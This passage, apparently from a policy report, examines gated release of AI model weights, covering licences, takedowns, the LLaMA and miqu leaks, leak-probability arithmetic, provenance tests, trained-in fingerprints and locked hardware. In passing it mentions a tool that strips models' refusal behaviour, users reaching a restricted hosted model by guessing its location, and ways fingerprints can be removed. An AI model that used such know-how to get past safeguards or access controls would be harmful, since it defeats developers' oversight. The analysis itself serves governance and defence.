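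Anti-hacking law gives the developer little more help. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone with lawful access to a computer does not break the federal hacking law merely by using that access for a forbidden purpose. Henderson and Lemley conclude that removing a downloaded model's safeguards is not hacking either. The developer could more easily pursue someone who used a stolen password to get through the gate than the start-up, which did not break into anything.

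### Takedown notices

A developer can try to get leaked copies removed without suing anyone. Under the DMCA, a copyright owner can send a notice to the website hosting the material. The website has a strong reason to comply, because prompt removal protects it from liability for what its users post. It does not have to decide whether the copyright claim is correct.

Meta sent a copyright takedown notice to GitHub, a code-sharing website, on 20 March 2023, after the first LLaMA model leaked (Meta, 2023). Because Meta alleged that all or most copies of the repository it had named were also infringing, GitHub applied the notice to a network of 403 repositories. The notice thus covered more copies than Meta could have pursued through individual lawsuits.

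But a user can dispute a takedown notice by sending a counter-notice. The website then normally restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright owner sues. The developer must therefore either ask a court to decide whether copyright protects weights or let the files return. Henderson and Lemley report that as LLaMA spread and people began to contest the notices, Meta eventually gave up sending them.

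Notices also work only if the host responds. They do little against file-sharing networks in which users send one another the weights directly, or against a website in a country that ignores American requests.

### Foreign defendants

Suppose the start-up is in another country. The licence may require disputes to go to a Californian court, but the start-up never accepted that clause. Even if the developer wins there, it may need a court in the start-up's country to enforce the judgment.

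Arbitrators' decisions are often easier to enforce abroad, because most countries have signed a treaty that obliges their courts to recognise them. This helps against a foreign university that agreed to arbitrate, but not against the start-up.

The developer could sue in the start-up's own country, where the law might help or hurt its case. In China, the Douyin ruling would give it an argument that may not be available under American law. If Moonshot, a Chinese developer, sued an American cloud firm for selling Kimi K3 without permission, it would need to persuade an American court either that copyright covers the weights or that the firm had agreed to the licence and preemption did not apply.

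A developer can also turn to companies within legal reach that do business with the start-up. The start-up may rent computers from an American cloud firm or sell through an American app store, and either might drop a customer accused of using stolen weights.

### Pressure without a lawsuit

A large company may follow a licence even if a court would not enforce it, because its lawyers can't be sure how a case would end and a licence fee may cost less than a long dispute. Huxiu says the new Chinese licences have so far mainly served as a basis for negotiation. DigitalOcean has signed an agreement with Moonshot, although nobody has tested the K3 licence in court.

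Losing future access can matter more to a licensee than paying damages. Moonshot could withhold early access to its next model from a host that ignored the licence, and a developer could refuse a university's next application. This threat works only on organisations that want something more from the developer, so it would not deter the start-up, which already has the model it needs.

A legal letter can be enough to make a small project comply, because volunteers have little reason to pay for a test case, even one they might win. The Heretic project, which makes a tool for removing language models' tendency to refuse requests, deleted all its versions of Llama after receiving a legal notice on Meta's behalf, according to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*.

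Publicity is another form of pressure. Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing* describes two disputes from March 2026. Cursor, a coding tool, launched a feature based on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 without crediting it, and the Japanese company Rakuten deleted the MIT licence file from a model built on DeepSeek V3. Publicity puts more pressure on firms with well-known brands than on an anonymous leaker, who has no reputation to protect.

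Developers may have their own reasons to stay out of court. A developer that sued and lost would show every other user that its licence was weak. Many AI companies train on material collected from other people's websites, sometimes in breach of those websites' terms. If such a company persuaded a court to enforce its licence terms strictly, website owners could use the ruling against it.

Informal pressure works best on people who were already inclined to follow the rules. Henderson and Lemley warn that terms that may be unenforceable can deter honest research without stopping malicious users. Their example is Meta's licence for Llama 3.2, which bans users from getting around the model's safety measures and makes no exception for researchers testing them. They would prefer legislators to ban harmful uses directly, since a law would apply even to users who had never agreed to a licence.

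At present, a developer risks little by including a term that no court would enforce. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) discusses making problematic terms void and penalising companies that accumulate unenforceable ones. Penalties would give developers a reason to remove doubtful bans, but they could also discourage developers from prohibiting misuse when the legal status of the prohibition is uncertain.

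## What happens when one recipient leaks the weights?

Gated release keeps a model exclusive only while every recipient keeps the weights private. If one recipient posts them online, anyone can download them, including people the developer refused. The two best-known cases are Meta's first LLaMA, which leaked in 2023, and a Mistral model called "miqu", which leaked in 2024.

### LLaMA: seven days

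Meta opened applications for LLaMA on 24 February 2023. Approved researchers could download four versions, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. On Friday 3 March, a 4chan user posted a link to the files on BitTorrent, a network in which people download pieces of a file from one another, so there is no central server to shut down. The leak came a week after Meta began taking requests, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Someone also proposed adding the link to Meta's GitHub page, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*.

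Meta did not deny the leak. In a statement printed in Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, the company conceded that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended its release strategy. The statement did not identify whose copy had leaked. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta would continue its open research.

Meta tried to get copies removed. In *Legal issue(s)* on Hugging Face, osanseviero announced that Meta had asked the site to take down a LLaMA page. osanseviero also invited Meta and the page's owner to respond in public. By 20 March, when Meta sent GitHub the takedown notice described earlier, the files had been circulating for 17 days.

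People soon ran the models on modest equipment. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that one user ran the largest version on a single data-centre chip, and that Simon Willison ran the 13-billion-parameter version on a laptop. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer, turned LLaMA into a chatbot that users prompted to produce hate speech. But Ortega said he had downloaded the model legitimately, so this might have happened even without the leak.

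On 6 June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and the senior Republican of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Mark Zuckerberg. They argued that Meta should have known the model would spread, and complained that the model had few built-in safeguards. For example, LLaMA wrote a note from a fake son asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. The senators asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered offering an API or a sandbox instead.

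Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but told Meta's staff that the company remained committed to open science, according to VentureBeat. Christopher Manning, director of Stanford's AI laboratory, told the publication that releasing LLaMA was not an unacceptable risk, because the model was less capable than the largest closed ones. A state-backed institute in the United Arab Emirates had also published a better model by then, so Manning thought keeping LLaMA private would have made little difference to how far such models spread.

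Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July, free for research and commercial use. Meta (2023) cited "more than 100,000 requests" for the first model as evidence of demand and did not mention the leak, so it is unclear how much the leak influenced the decision. Meta had stopped trying to keep the weights from the public, but the new licence restricted the very largest companies, which Fortune (2023) described as a move to lock out rivals.

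### Miqu: at most four months

On or about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. VentureBeat reports that people guessed the name stood for "Mistral quantized". A few days later Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a company Mistral had approved for early access had leaked the model.

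Mensch said Mistral gave the model to "a few selected customers", so even a small group can leak. Mistral did not disclose when this customer got its copy. But Mensch said the main training finished on the day Mistral released another model, Mistral 7B (27 September 2023), so access stayed restricted for four months at most.

Mistral reacted much more mildly than Meta. Mensch commented on the leaked model's page, suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", but did not demand the model's removal. In the discussion that followed, titled *Might consider attribution*, one user asked Mensch to release the whole model since it was no longer secret. Another called the model stolen and complained that such behaviour makes people stop contributing to open projects.

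Mensch called miqu an old model, and the leaked copy was compressed, which may explain Mistral's relaxed response. But the leak could have cost Mistral some business, because it gave some customers a free substitute for Mistral Medium, which the company sold only as a hosted service. According to The Decoder, miqu matched or beat Mistral's best open model on most measures in early tests by users, and sometimes beat Medium.

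### Other leaks, and the record since 2025

In the summer of 2023, Stability AI lost control of the weights of SDXL 0.9, an image model. It had offered them to researchers first and planned an open release in mid-July, but copies reached file-sharing sites before then. On Hugging Face, multimodalart passed on Stability AI's request to remove leaked SDXL files, and the user who had posted them deleted the folder (*Legal issue(s)*). Civitai (2023), a website for sharing image models, logged that Stability AI let everyone download the model on 9 July. Two days later users had to apply again, but Stability AI accepted every application. The leak therefore brought public access forward by only a few weeks.

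No similar leak of gated weights seems to have become public in 2025 or 2026. This is only weak evidence that gates have become more secure, because a recipient who sells a copy privately may never be noticed, and many developers now publish their weights openly. OpenAI acknowledged that some details of its gpt-oss models leaked shortly before their release in August 2025, but it was about to publish the weights itself.

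The closest recent case involved hosted access. Anthropic had offered its Mythos model to about 40 organisations, but members of a private chat group began using it on the day Anthropic announced it in April 2026. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed where the model was located online. The group did not get the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off its access. Meta and Mistral could not do that to people who had downloaded LLaMA or miqu.

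### Why honest users lose most

A leak removes most of the developer's power to exclude outsiders, which turns the club good into something close to a public good. It still differs slightly from an open release, because a company that uses leaked weights takes a legal risk, and websites may remove the files.

The terms of the licence do not change for the people who accepted it:

| Person | Before the leak | After the leak |
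|---|---|---|
| Approved researcher | Has the weights and must follow the licence | No change |
| Outsider who respects the developer's wishes | Has no weights | Could get them but does not |
| Outsider who ignores the developer's wishes | Has no weights | Has the weights and has accepted no terms |

Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that the leak left LLaMA "in the worst place of all", because the public still had limited access while any malicious person could find a copy. *Runaway LLaMA* notes that a Stanford team held back the weights of Alpaca, its version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, while it discussed the matter with Meta, even though anyone could already download LLaMA.

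Paying members would also lose out. In the earlier example, a single owner charges 150 members $1.5 million each. If the weights leaked the day after the members paid, their competitors could get the same model for free. The owner would keep the $225 million but would struggle to sell more memberships, except to firms that wanted technical support or legal certainty.

A developer can reduce this unfairness by relaxing the terms for everyone, as Stability AI briefly did. Keeping the terms mostly restricts people who would have behaved well anyway. But relaxing them gives up the developer's remaining control over large companies and shows future recipients that a leak can force a developer to open a model.

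### The chance of at least one leak

Suppose each of *n* recipients has the same chance, *q*, of leaking the weights within a year, whatever the others do. Each recipient keeps them private with probability 1 − *q*, and all of them do so with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

The table uses an assumed *q* of 1%. The last column gives the average wait for the first leak if the risk stays the same from year to year.

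| Recipients | Chance of a leak within a year | Risk added by one more recipient | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 percentage point | No leak |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.90 points | 10 years |
| 100 | 63.4% | 0.37 points | 1 year |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.0001 points | 5 weeks |

The 101st recipient adds only 0.37 percentage points to the chance of a leak, because there is already a 63% chance that one of the first 100 will leak the weights, in which case they are no longer secret whatever the newcomer does.

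A gate can therefore protect secrecy only while the club is small. To keep the yearly chance of a leak below 10%, a developer could admit 10 recipients if each one's yearly chance of leaking, *q*, were 1%, or 105 if it were 0.1%. A release as large as OPT-175B's, with 668 recipients, would stay below 10% only if *q* were under about 1 in 6,300. The risk also builds up over time, so 20 recipients over five years are as likely to produce a leak as 100 over one year.

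Nobody knows the real value of *q*. The LLaMA leak does not reveal it, because it is unclear how many people Meta had admitted by 3 March. The leak could have come from one careless recipient in a small group or from one of several thousand who were mostly careful.

Developers may also underestimate *n* by counting organisations instead of people. David Lindner, a security executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the roughly 40 companies probably had access to Mythos. Suppose a developer gives weights to 40 companies and assumes each has a 1% chance of leaking them. It would expect a 33% chance of a leak. If 50 people at each company could copy the files, and each had a 0.1% chance of leaking them, the actual chance would be 86%.

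### When recipients differ or share a weakness

Recipients are unlikely to be equally risky. Suppose 99 careful recipients each have a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights and one careless recipient has a 50% chance. The chance of at least one leak is about 55%. If all 100 had the same average risk, it would be 45%, so the simple formula slightly understates the danger here. Refusing the careless recipient would cut the chance to about 9%, while refusing a careful one would barely change it. Vetting can therefore help a great deal if the developer can identify the riskiest recipients.

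The formula also assumes that leaks are independent. If recipients' risks rise and fall together, leaks tend to cluster in the same years, and the chance of at least one can be lower. Suppose each year is equally likely to be safe, when nobody leaks, or dangerous, when each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking. Each recipient's average risk is still 1%, but the chance of at least one leak among 100 recipients falls from 63% to 43%.

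A shared weakness usually adds to the recipients' existing risks. If 10 recipients store their copies with the same cloud contractor, and the contractor has a 5% chance of having the files stolen, the chance of a leak rises from 9.6% to about 14%. With 100 recipients, it rises only from 63% to 65%. Shared weaknesses therefore matter most to small clubs, which otherwise have the best chance of avoiding a leak. A developer that vets each recipient separately will miss this problem, so it also needs to ask where they all keep the files.

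### Should the developer admit a few people or many?

The simplified version of Buchanan's club model gave a single best club size because crowding did more harm as the club grew. Leak risk works differently, because each new member adds less risk than the one before.

Suppose a leak would cause $10 million of harm, each recipient gains $50,000 from access, and *q* is 1%. The first recipient adds $100,000 to the expected harm, twice what they gain. From the 70th onwards, each recipient adds less expected harm than they gain.

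| Recipients | Total gain | Expected harm from a leak | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.5 million | $0.96 million | −$0.46 million |
| 69 | $3.45 million | $5 million | −$1.55 million |
| 160 | $8 million | $8 million | About zero |
| 500 | $25 million | $9.9 million | +$15.1 million |

With these numbers, the developer should admit either nobody or several hundred people. A club of about 70 is the worst choice, because the weights will probably leak before long and few people benefit in the meantime.

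A small club makes sense if a few recipients gain far more than everyone else. Ten laboratories that each gained $300,000 from testing the model would produce $3 million in benefits and less than $1 million in expected harm. A large club may never be worthwhile for a dangerous model. If a leak would cause $1 billion of harm, about 20,000 recipients would each have to gain $50,000 to offset it.

These calculations assume that the first leak causes all the harm. If recipients can also misuse the model privately, each new recipient adds the full risk of private misuse, however many have already joined.

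### Leaked originals and derivative models

A leak of the original file gives outsiders the same weights the developer gave its recipients. A derivative model has different weights, because someone has fine-tuned, compressed or merged the originals. Sharing it may be lawful or unlawful, depending on the licence.

Miqu was a leaked Mistral model derived from Llama 2, which Meta had published under terms that allowed commercial use. Mistral trained the model from Llama 2's weights, a normal use of a public model, and gave a quantized copy to a customer, whose employee leaked it. VentureBeat reports that another user soon posted an "unquantized" version, which existed only because of the leak. This version stored the numbers in a more standard format but could not recover the precision lost when Mistral quantized the model.

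Posting a derivative of a gated model can do as much damage as posting the original. A fine-tuned copy usually keeps most of the original's abilities, and anyone who has it can train it further. A licence that banned sharing the original but let recipients publish complete derivatives would therefore leave a large gap in the access controls.

Researchers can avoid this by publishing only the differences between their model's weights and the original's. If a weight was 10 in the original and 12 after fine-tuning, they would publish 2. Someone with an approved copy of the original could add the differences to it and rebuild the new model, but an outsider without the original could not. Once the original has leaked, outsiders can rebuild the new model too.

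When a model is already public, a dispute over derivatives concerns the licence terms rather than secrecy. The Heretic project deleted its versions of Llama after Meta's legal notice, but people could still get Llama from Meta and modify it themselves.

### What a gate still achieves after a leak

Gating delays the spread of a model even if the weights eventually leak. The delay was a week for LLaMA and perhaps a few months for miqu. The value of the delay also depends on how soon someone else publishes an equivalent model. A better model than LLaMA was publicly available about three months after the leak, so even a gate that never leaked would have had a limited effect on what outsiders could do.

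Even a short delay before a leak can be useful if recipients use it to prepare. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Mozilla used its early access to Mythos to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Recipients of gated weights could do similar work, but they would have to finish before the weights leaked, and they could not know when that would happen.

The licence can still deter large firms from using the leaked weights if they fear a lawsuit or want access to the developer's next model. This protects some of the developer's revenue, but does little about misuse by people who run the model privately.

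The developer also keeps its list of recipients, so it can warn them, ask them to check their systems and refuse the next application from anyone it finds responsible. If all the copies are identical, the developer may not be able to tell which of hundreds of recipients leaked the file, so some developers mark each copy. Mensch said that Mistral had watermarked the leaked version of miqu.

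## Can a developer detect a breach and trace it to a recipient?

A developer that finds a suspicious model online has to work out whether that model was derived from its own and, if so, whose copy leaked. It may also want to know whether a recipient that lawfully holds the weights is breaking the licence. Evidence that settles one of these questions may not help with the others.

| Question | Evidence needed | What the developer must see |
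|---|---|---|
| Does this model derive from ours? | A trait that the two models would not share by chance | The weights or the outputs, though the weights give more reliable results |
| Which recipient's copy was it? | A mark unique to each copy, and a record of who received it | The weights or the outputs, depending on the mark |
| Is a lawful holder breaking the terms? | Facts about customers, revenue and purpose | The holder's records, since the model itself reveals little |

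### Comparing two sets of weights

Training starts from random numbers, and the finished weights keep traces of them. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) look for these traces in a model's hidden units, small components that each respond to some pattern in the input. The order of the units is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect unit 17 in one model to resemble unit 17 in a separately trained model. In a fine-tuned copy, however, unit 17 usually does resemble unit 17 in the original. The test pairs each unit with its closest counterpart in the other model and measures how well the pairing follows the original order.

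Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 public models with the same architecture. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and the test identified them all. For these pairs, the p-value, which is the chance of seeing a match at least this close between independent models, was practically zero. One of the models had trained on 750 billion more tokens than its ancestor, Llama 2, an addition equal to 37.5% of Llama 2's own training. The researchers also trained two nearly identical models on the same data from different random starts, and the test did not flag them as related.

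Compression does not necessarily hide a model's origin either. A second version of the test, which can compare models of different sizes, identified the layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Meta had cut down to make a smaller one. The first version confirmed that miqu came from Llama 2, although Mistral had quantized the copy that leaked. A model's origin is harder to detect when someone deliberately disguises it. The second version resists disguise better than the first but has no mathematical guarantee against false alarms.

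A match shows that two models are related, but not that one derives from the other. For example, if two companies each fine-tune Llama 2, their models will match. A developer that built on a public model would therefore need to show that the suspect model shares something with its own that the public model lacks. The test also treats a model trained only on another model's answers as independent, so it can't detect distillation.

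These results also don't apply to every kind of model. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that weight-based methods developed for text models worked much less well on models that also handle other input, such as images.

### Testing a model through its answers

A company that runs a suspicious model on its own servers will rarely hand over the weights, so the developer may have only the model's outputs to examine. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes output-based methods as less reliable because outputs vary more than weights do. Checking only whether two models behave alike can mislead. Zhu and colleagues found that Code Llama, a derivative of Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 in its predictions than two unrelated models did.

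*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a more distinctive trait, the trace that the order of the training data leaves in a model. Language models retain recent training examples better than earlier ones, and developers usually shuffle the examples at random. A developer that kept a record of the order can measure the probability the suspect model assigns to each of many passages from the training data. If passages seen later in training tend to score higher, the suspect probably derives from the developer's model. An independent model could show this pattern only by chance, so the developer can calculate the risk of a false alarm exactly.

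The effect is tiny for any one passage but clear over thousands. The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of research models whose training data is public. In all but six cases, the p-value was at most about 1 in 100 million. Three of the exceptions had become much worse at predicting text like their training data, so their makers had avoided detection only by damaging the model.

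These tests used 100,000 tokens for Pythia and 5 million for OLMo. At Kimi K3's usual input price, 5 million tokens would cost $15, far less than a legal dispute would. The test works best if the service provides the probability of each token, but it also produced low p-values when the researchers had to estimate the probabilities from text replies.

Identifying a model from already published text, such as a social media account's posts, is harder. One version of the test needs at least several hundred thousand tokens. Another needs only a few hundred, but the developer must retrain copies of its model on reshuffled data for comparison. With 640 tokens from a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the median p-value was about 0.0014. That might justify further investigation but not an accusation, especially if the developer had checked hundreds of accounts. In small-scale trials, this version also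 lost its power after the model was fine-tuned on a number of documents equal to 1% of its original training set.

An outside expert can repeat the test only if the developer discloses some of its training data, which many developers avoid because of copyright claims. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only a harmless part, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

### Fingerprints trained into the model

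A developer can also add a fingerprint before releasing the weights. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a model on secret pairs of prompts and responses. Each prompt looks like an ordinary request, and each response is sensible but unusual. The developer can later send the prompts to a suspicious service and count how many of the secret responses come back, without needing to see the weights.

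The researchers added 24,576 such pairs to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without a significant drop in its benchmark scores. An earlier method with natural-looking prompts had damaged the model after 256. Ordinary fine-tuning erased some of the fingerprints. After training on a standard set of instructions, a model given 1,024 fingerprints kept 77% of them, and one given 8,192 kept more than 60%. Weaker protection of the model's abilities raised survival from 77% to 97% but lowered the average benchmark score from 61.1 to 58.0.

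Having many fingerprints reduces the risk of a false alarm. In the main experiments, the researchers picked each response at random from three candidates, so an unrelated model should give the right one at most a third of the time. Suppose the developer tries *M* prompts and claims the model if more than *m* responses match. The chance of wrongly claiming an unrelated model is then at most:

exp(−(2/*M*) × (*m* − *M*/3)²)

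This limit is 24% with 10 prompts and a threshold of six matches, which is far too high, but it falls to about 1 in 1.5 million with 100 prompts and a threshold of 60. A fine-tuned derivative that kept 77% of its fingerprints would still comfortably pass the 100-prompt test.

Each check may reveal the prompts it uses, so a cautious developer would use each prompt only once. A model with 1,024 fingerprints would allow ten checks of 100 prompts. Proving the claim in public would also use up fingerprints. Someone who tries to remove or suppress the fingerprints may succeed, so a failed check does not prove that a model is unrelated.

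### A different mark for each recipient

None of these methods can identify a leaker if every recipient got the same file. *EmbTracker* (2026) makes this point about federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together without pooling their data. A watermark common to all copies can prove that the model belongs to the group but can't show which member leaked it.

Google's identifiers for AlphaFold 3 distinguish between recipients, but an identifier stored alongside the weights might not survive an ordinary change of file format, and it doesn't help when the developer can see only a service's answers. A mark in the model's behaviour can work in both situations. *CLMTracing* (2025) proposes such marks for models that write code. It uses meaningless strings, which attract little attention because real programs contain similar-looking keys and memory addresses.

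Recipients are harder to trace if they pool their copies, because differences between the copies can expose the fingerprints. Nasery and colleagues address this by giving recipients overlapping sets of fingerprints. In a test with 2,048 copies and 2,048 fingerprints, each copy had a 24.3% chance of receiving each fingerprint, so it carried about 500. To trace a leak, the developer tries all the fingerprints on the leaked copy. For each one that works, the developer gives a point to every recipient whose copy contains it, and the recipient with the most points becomes the suspect.

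Any three copies in this scheme share about 29 fingerprints. If three recipients pool their copies, the combined service should still give the secret response to those 29 prompts, because all three copies give it. An innocent recipient's copy would contain only about seven of the 29. The test identified at least one of the three colluders almost every time, but it isn't guaranteed to find all three.

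By the researchers' formula, guaranteeing a result against five colluders takes roughly 770 times as many fingerprints as against three. They expect large groups to be rare, because a service that runs five copies for every request costs five times as much. They did not test colluders who also fine-tuned the model. *BlackCATT* (2026), which proposes a tracing method for federated learning, describes several earlier schemes of this kind as proofs of concept, so the technique may not be ready for routine use.

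### The risk of accusing an innocent recipient

A false-match rate that sounds low can produce many false accusations when the developer compares a leaked file with a long list of recipients. Suppose the method wrongly matches an innocent recipient once in 10,000 comparisons. If the developer checks 1,000 innocent recipients, the chance of at least one false match is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 9.5%

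| False-match rate | One suspect | 1,000 recipients | 1,000 recipients and ten separate leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.00001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

The developer might tell a court that the odds of a coincidental match were 1 in 10,000, and the court might mistake this for the chance that the accused is innocent, which could be much higher. Suppose the file is equally likely to have come from the developer's own servers or from a recipient, and the method recognises a guilty recipient's mark 90% of the time. If exactly one of the 1,000 recipients matches, the chance that this recipient is innocent is about 11%. If the odds of a coincidental match were 1 in 10 million instead, it would be about 0.01%.

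The developer can lower the risk by using more fingerprints or by looking for independent evidence, such as a download shortly before the leak. At very low false-match rates, clerical mistakes become the main danger. For example, if the developer recorded the wrong recipient for 1 copy in 1,000, that error would be 10,000 times as likely as a false match at a rate of 1 in 10 million.

Even a correct match shows only which copy leaked, and a thief might have taken that copy from a careful recipient. The developer would have good reason to ask the recipient for its access logs, but not yet to accuse it of leaking the weights on purpose.

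### When the holder is allowed to have the weights

Fingerprints are much less useful against a lawful holder, because the developer already knows that the holder has the model. If a cloud firm sells access to Kimi K3 without an agreement, a fingerprint could show that the service runs on K3, but Moonshot would still have to show that the firm's type of business and revenue mean it needs an agreement. Use for a prohibited purpose is even harder to detect. If a recipient used MiniMax M3 for military planning on its own servers, MiniMax would probably find out only from an insider, because MiniMax has no right to audit.

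A developer investigating a licensee has far weaker powers than Congress, and even two congressional committees found much of the use of Chinese open-weight models hard to track. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party spent seven months examining how American companies use these models. They obtained internal evaluation records and written answers from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The committees attributed the difficulty to people's ability to adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products.

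### Licence terms that disappear in public code

Software on public websites is easier to study. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) followed licences from models on Hugging Face to the programs that use them. They started with 9,112 popular models, searched GitHub for Python code that mentioned them, and checked that the code ran the model. Across 362,424 links, they compared each model's licence with the licences in the project that used it.

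The licences conflicted in 128,568 cases, or 35.5%. In 85% of these conflicts, the model had a licence written specifically for AI, often with limits on use, and the project had a permissive software licence such as MIT. Only 0.4% of projects that used such a model kept a licence of the same kind, compared with 6.7% for models under non-commercial licences.

These figures do not prove that a third of developers broke a licence. A program can download a model from Hugging Face instead of containing its weights, and its developer may have meant the MIT licence to cover only the program. Jewitt and colleagues still count this as a conflict because many AI licences require applications to include the original terms, even if the program's own code has a different licence. The conflict rate depends heavily on this rule. It was 3.2% under European Union compatibility rules, which were not written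 for AI licences, and 1.1% under rules from an earlier study. Wrong licence labels on Hugging Face could also distort the count.

The study shows that programs built on a model often have licences that leave out the model's restrictions, so somebody who reads only the program's licence may never learn that the model forbids commercial use. Flow-down clauses are meant to prevent this, but on this evidence they often fail. Many of the failures look like carelessness, since the researchers' software could suggest a compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and programs. A gated release might do better because each direct recipient has at least seen the terms, but the study did not measure gated models separately.

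### Cursor's Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

Cursor launched its Composer 2 coding model in March 2026 without mentioning that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A developer called Fynn found out within hours, as VentureBeat reports. Fynn inspected the requests that Cursor's software sent over the internet and saw a model name containing "kimi-k2p5-rl". Cursor had blocked this kind of inspection for its previous model, and it soon did so again.

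According to BestHub's *Is Cursor's Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?*, Moonshot's staff found that Composer 2's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, was identical to Kimi's, and publicly questioned whether Cursor had complied with the licence and paid. A matching tokenizer is weaker evidence than a fingerprint, because a company can reuse another model's tokenizer in a model it trains from scratch.

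The dispute ended quickly. Cursor confirmed the connection, and its co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission a mistake. On 20 March, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an "authorized commercial partnership" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the starting point.

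It is unclear whether Cursor ever broke the licence. Kimi K2.5's terms require a commercial product to display the model's name if it has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue, according to Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026). BestHub argues that Cursor's $29.3 billion valuation puts it over the threshold, but a company's valuation does not establish its monthly revenue. Moonshot did not say whether the partnership waived the requirement. Cursor released Composer 2.5, also based on Kimi K2.5, in May. By November it was considering dropping Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to Constantin's *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (2026).

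Fynn identified the base model from a label that Cursor had forgotten to hide, without a statistical test. Such a test might have failed, because Cursor had changed the model so much. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 came from the base model, so Cursor's own training used about three times as much computing as the base model had. The most heavily retrained model that Zhu and colleagues describe had received 37.5% more training data than its ancestor. Amounts of computing and training data are not directly comparable, but Composer 2 probably lies well outside the range that Zhu and colleagues tested.

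### Delivering weights on locked hardware

A developer could instead try to prevent copying by encrypting the weights so that only certain machines can read them. It sends the encrypted files to a server whose chips have a protected area. The server uses a key built into its hardware to prove that it is genuine and running approved software. The developer then releases the decryption key, and the chips decrypt and run the model inside the protected area. The recipient can send prompts and receive answers but can't read the weights.

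This would give a hospital the main benefit of having its own copy, because patient records would stay on its premises. The developer would also regain some of the control it has with hosted access. It could issue keys that expire, so it could enforce a termination clause without the recipient's help. The approved software could also count tokens for billing.

But recipients would lose much of what makes weights useful. They could fine-tune or compress the model only if the approved software allowed it, and researchers could not study the weights directly. Large models also need many protected chips. Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights would need at least nine chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each, and the connections between the chips would also need protection.

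Security is hardest to guarantee when the recipient owns the machine. Cloud companies mainly use this technology to protect customers' data from the company's staff and other customers, in buildings with guards and cameras. A recipient can keep the server in a private room and spend months trying to break into it. Researchers with physical access to protected chips have repeatedly extracted secrets from them. Keeping the server in a trusted data centre would reduce this risk, but would then differ little from hosted access.

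Suppose locked hardware cut each recipient's yearly chance of leaking the weights from 1% to 0.1%. With 100 recipients, the yearly chance of at least one leak would fall from 63% to 9.5%. If all the recipients used the same chip, a 5% yearly chance of someone exploiting a flaw in it would raise that to about 14%. This is still a large improvement for a developer whose recipients only need to run the model. The hardware would not stop recipients from training a similar model on the original's answers, since it protects only the weights.

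## Does keeping outsiders out do more good than harm?

Even if the weights never leaked, gated release would reduce harm only if the misusers it kept out could do less damage without the model. It would also deny some honest people access.

### The case for exclusion

Exclusion is most valuable when a model would help attackers far more than defenders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave biology as an example in a July 2026 statement for the company. He worries that capable models could help people quickly turn widely available materials into pandemic-level viruses, while a defence would take several years even in the best case. Giving defenders the same model would not let them catch up in time.

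Software defenders can act faster, so a delay is more useful to them. If they get a model before attackers do, they can use it to find and repair flaws, as Mozilla did with Firefox. But a repair protects people only once they have installed it, so defenders need enough time to distribute repairs as well as make them.

Gated release can also raise money for the developer's next model. This is a weaker argument from the public's point of view, because much of the developer's profit is money its customers would otherwise have kept. The public gains only if the money pays for a useful model that nobody would have built without it.

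### When a similar model is free elsewhere

The main objection to a gate is that misusers may not need the gated model. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether gating one provider "actually controls the capability" or only determines who can get it easily. Its test case is Mythos, which Anthropic offered to a limited group in April 2026. By July, GLM 5.2, a Zhipu model that anyone can download, was almost as good as Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026).

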